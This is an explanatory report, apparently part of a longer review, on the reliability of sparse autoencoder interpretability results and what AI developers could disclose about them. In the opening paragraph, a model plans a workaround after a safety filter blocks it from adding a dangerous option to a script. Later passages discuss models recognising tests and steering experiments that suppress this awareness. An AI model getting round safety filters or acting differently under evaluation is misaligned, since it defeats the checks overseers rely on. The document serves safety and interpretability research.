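A second method sometimes changes the interpretation. When a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous option to a script, the model planned a workaround, and latents for evasion and policy violation activated. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into sentences, and those sentences described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of bypassing the check and did not show that the model considered this wrong.

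Short summaries of interpretability results can leave out details such as the settings used. The Claude Mythos 5 system card reports in a single sentence that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but adds that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

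Overall safety verdicts also depend on much more than SAEs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Negative results and tuning

Settings can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents help with probing. Developers could use probes to detect harmful requests or deception, but often with few examples or unreliable labels, so the team tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on SAE latents did not beat simple baselines.

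The team's other experiments show how an untuned baseline can mislead. SAEs first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, finding poor-quality datasets and classifying longer passages, and a paper written at that point would have reported three successes. The team then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs.

Tuning L0 probably wouldn't give SAEs a large lead over a strong baseline. In an L0 sweep by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, probing scores on one layer of Gemma 2 2B varied by only a few points. The sweep covered one SAE width and doesn't rule out gains from other changes, so SAE supporters could still argue that better-tuned SAEs might have won.

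The probing result is compatible with OpenAI's experience, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while OpenAI's team used an SAE to look for an explanation it didn't yet have. The team reported faster progress than with simpler methods. It also called its case relatively straightforward, since the misbehaviour was already known and easy to measure, and the models had changed only briefly and narrowly.

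### What developers could disclose

The items below would let readers judge most of the doubts raised above. Several need no new SAE.

| Disclosure | What readers could check | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAE configuration and library version | What the settings were, and what they mean in that version | None |
| Number of ranked latents that someone inspected | How thorough the search behind a "nothing found" result was | None |
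| Reconstruction scores on the test transcripts | Whether the SAE works on text of that kind and length | One evaluation |
| Results at every steering strength, with random controls of the same size | Whether the effect is specific to the latent | Model responses only |
| At least two more seeds | Whether the important latents reappear | New SAEs |
| Two or three other values of L0 or width | Whether the labels and effects stay the same | New SAEs |

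The steering controls would take less computation than the experiments the developers have already run. OpenAI tried 15 strengths for each of 40 latents on 44 questions, generating at least 26,400 responses. Testing ten random directions at the same strengths and on the same questions would need 6,600 more.

Training new SAEs on small models costs very little. Bloom estimated that training an SAE with 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens of GPT-2 activations cost about $10. At that price, a sweep over five values of L0 with three seeds each would cost about $150. Training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations takes roughly six hours on a consumer GPU and costs about $1.20. Compute is rarely a good reason to skip the sweep in an academic paper on a model of this size.

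A 15-run sweep may be too expensive for a frontier model. OpenAI's SAE had 42 times as many latents as Bloom's 50,000-latent SAE and trained on 136 times as many tokens. Multiplying these gives a crude estimate of 5,700 times the computation, which at Bloom's price would be about $57,000 for one SAE and $860,000 for the sweep. The real figures could be quite different, since GPT-4o probably has longer activation vectors and costs more to run, while large projects use faster hardware and more efficient code. A developer could instead train three small SAEs with different seeds, each with a tenth of the latents and a tenth of the tokens, which would add only about 3% to the SAE training cost. This wouldn't validate the large SAE directly, but it would show whether something like the toxic persona latent appears each time.

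Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold an SAE's settings than to withhold the SAE itself. OpenAI published the width, k, token count, batch size, learning rate and dead-latent window for an SAE on a closed model. Releasing the SAE's weights would have revealed more, including the length of GPT-4o's activation vectors. Training data may also be secret, but a developer can describe it in general terms, as OpenAI did. If a company won't publish this much, it could give the details to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusions.

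So far, outsiders have mostly scrutinized these settings by reading the published reports. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua commented on both the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 experiments while working on a similar steering project. He noted that Anthropic had steered only the middle layer of Opus 4.5 and that references to being tested still sometimes appeared in the model's output. He recommended sweeping over layers and steering strengths, and thought that steering several layers at once could probably eliminate those references.

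Another commenter objected that zero mentions wouldn't prove the awareness was gone, because steering might only make the model less willing to talk about it. Hua replied that the two effects are probably closely linked when the vectors come from contrasting prompts. Outside readers can't run the sweep he proposed because it requires access to Opus 4.5's activations, which Anthropic has.
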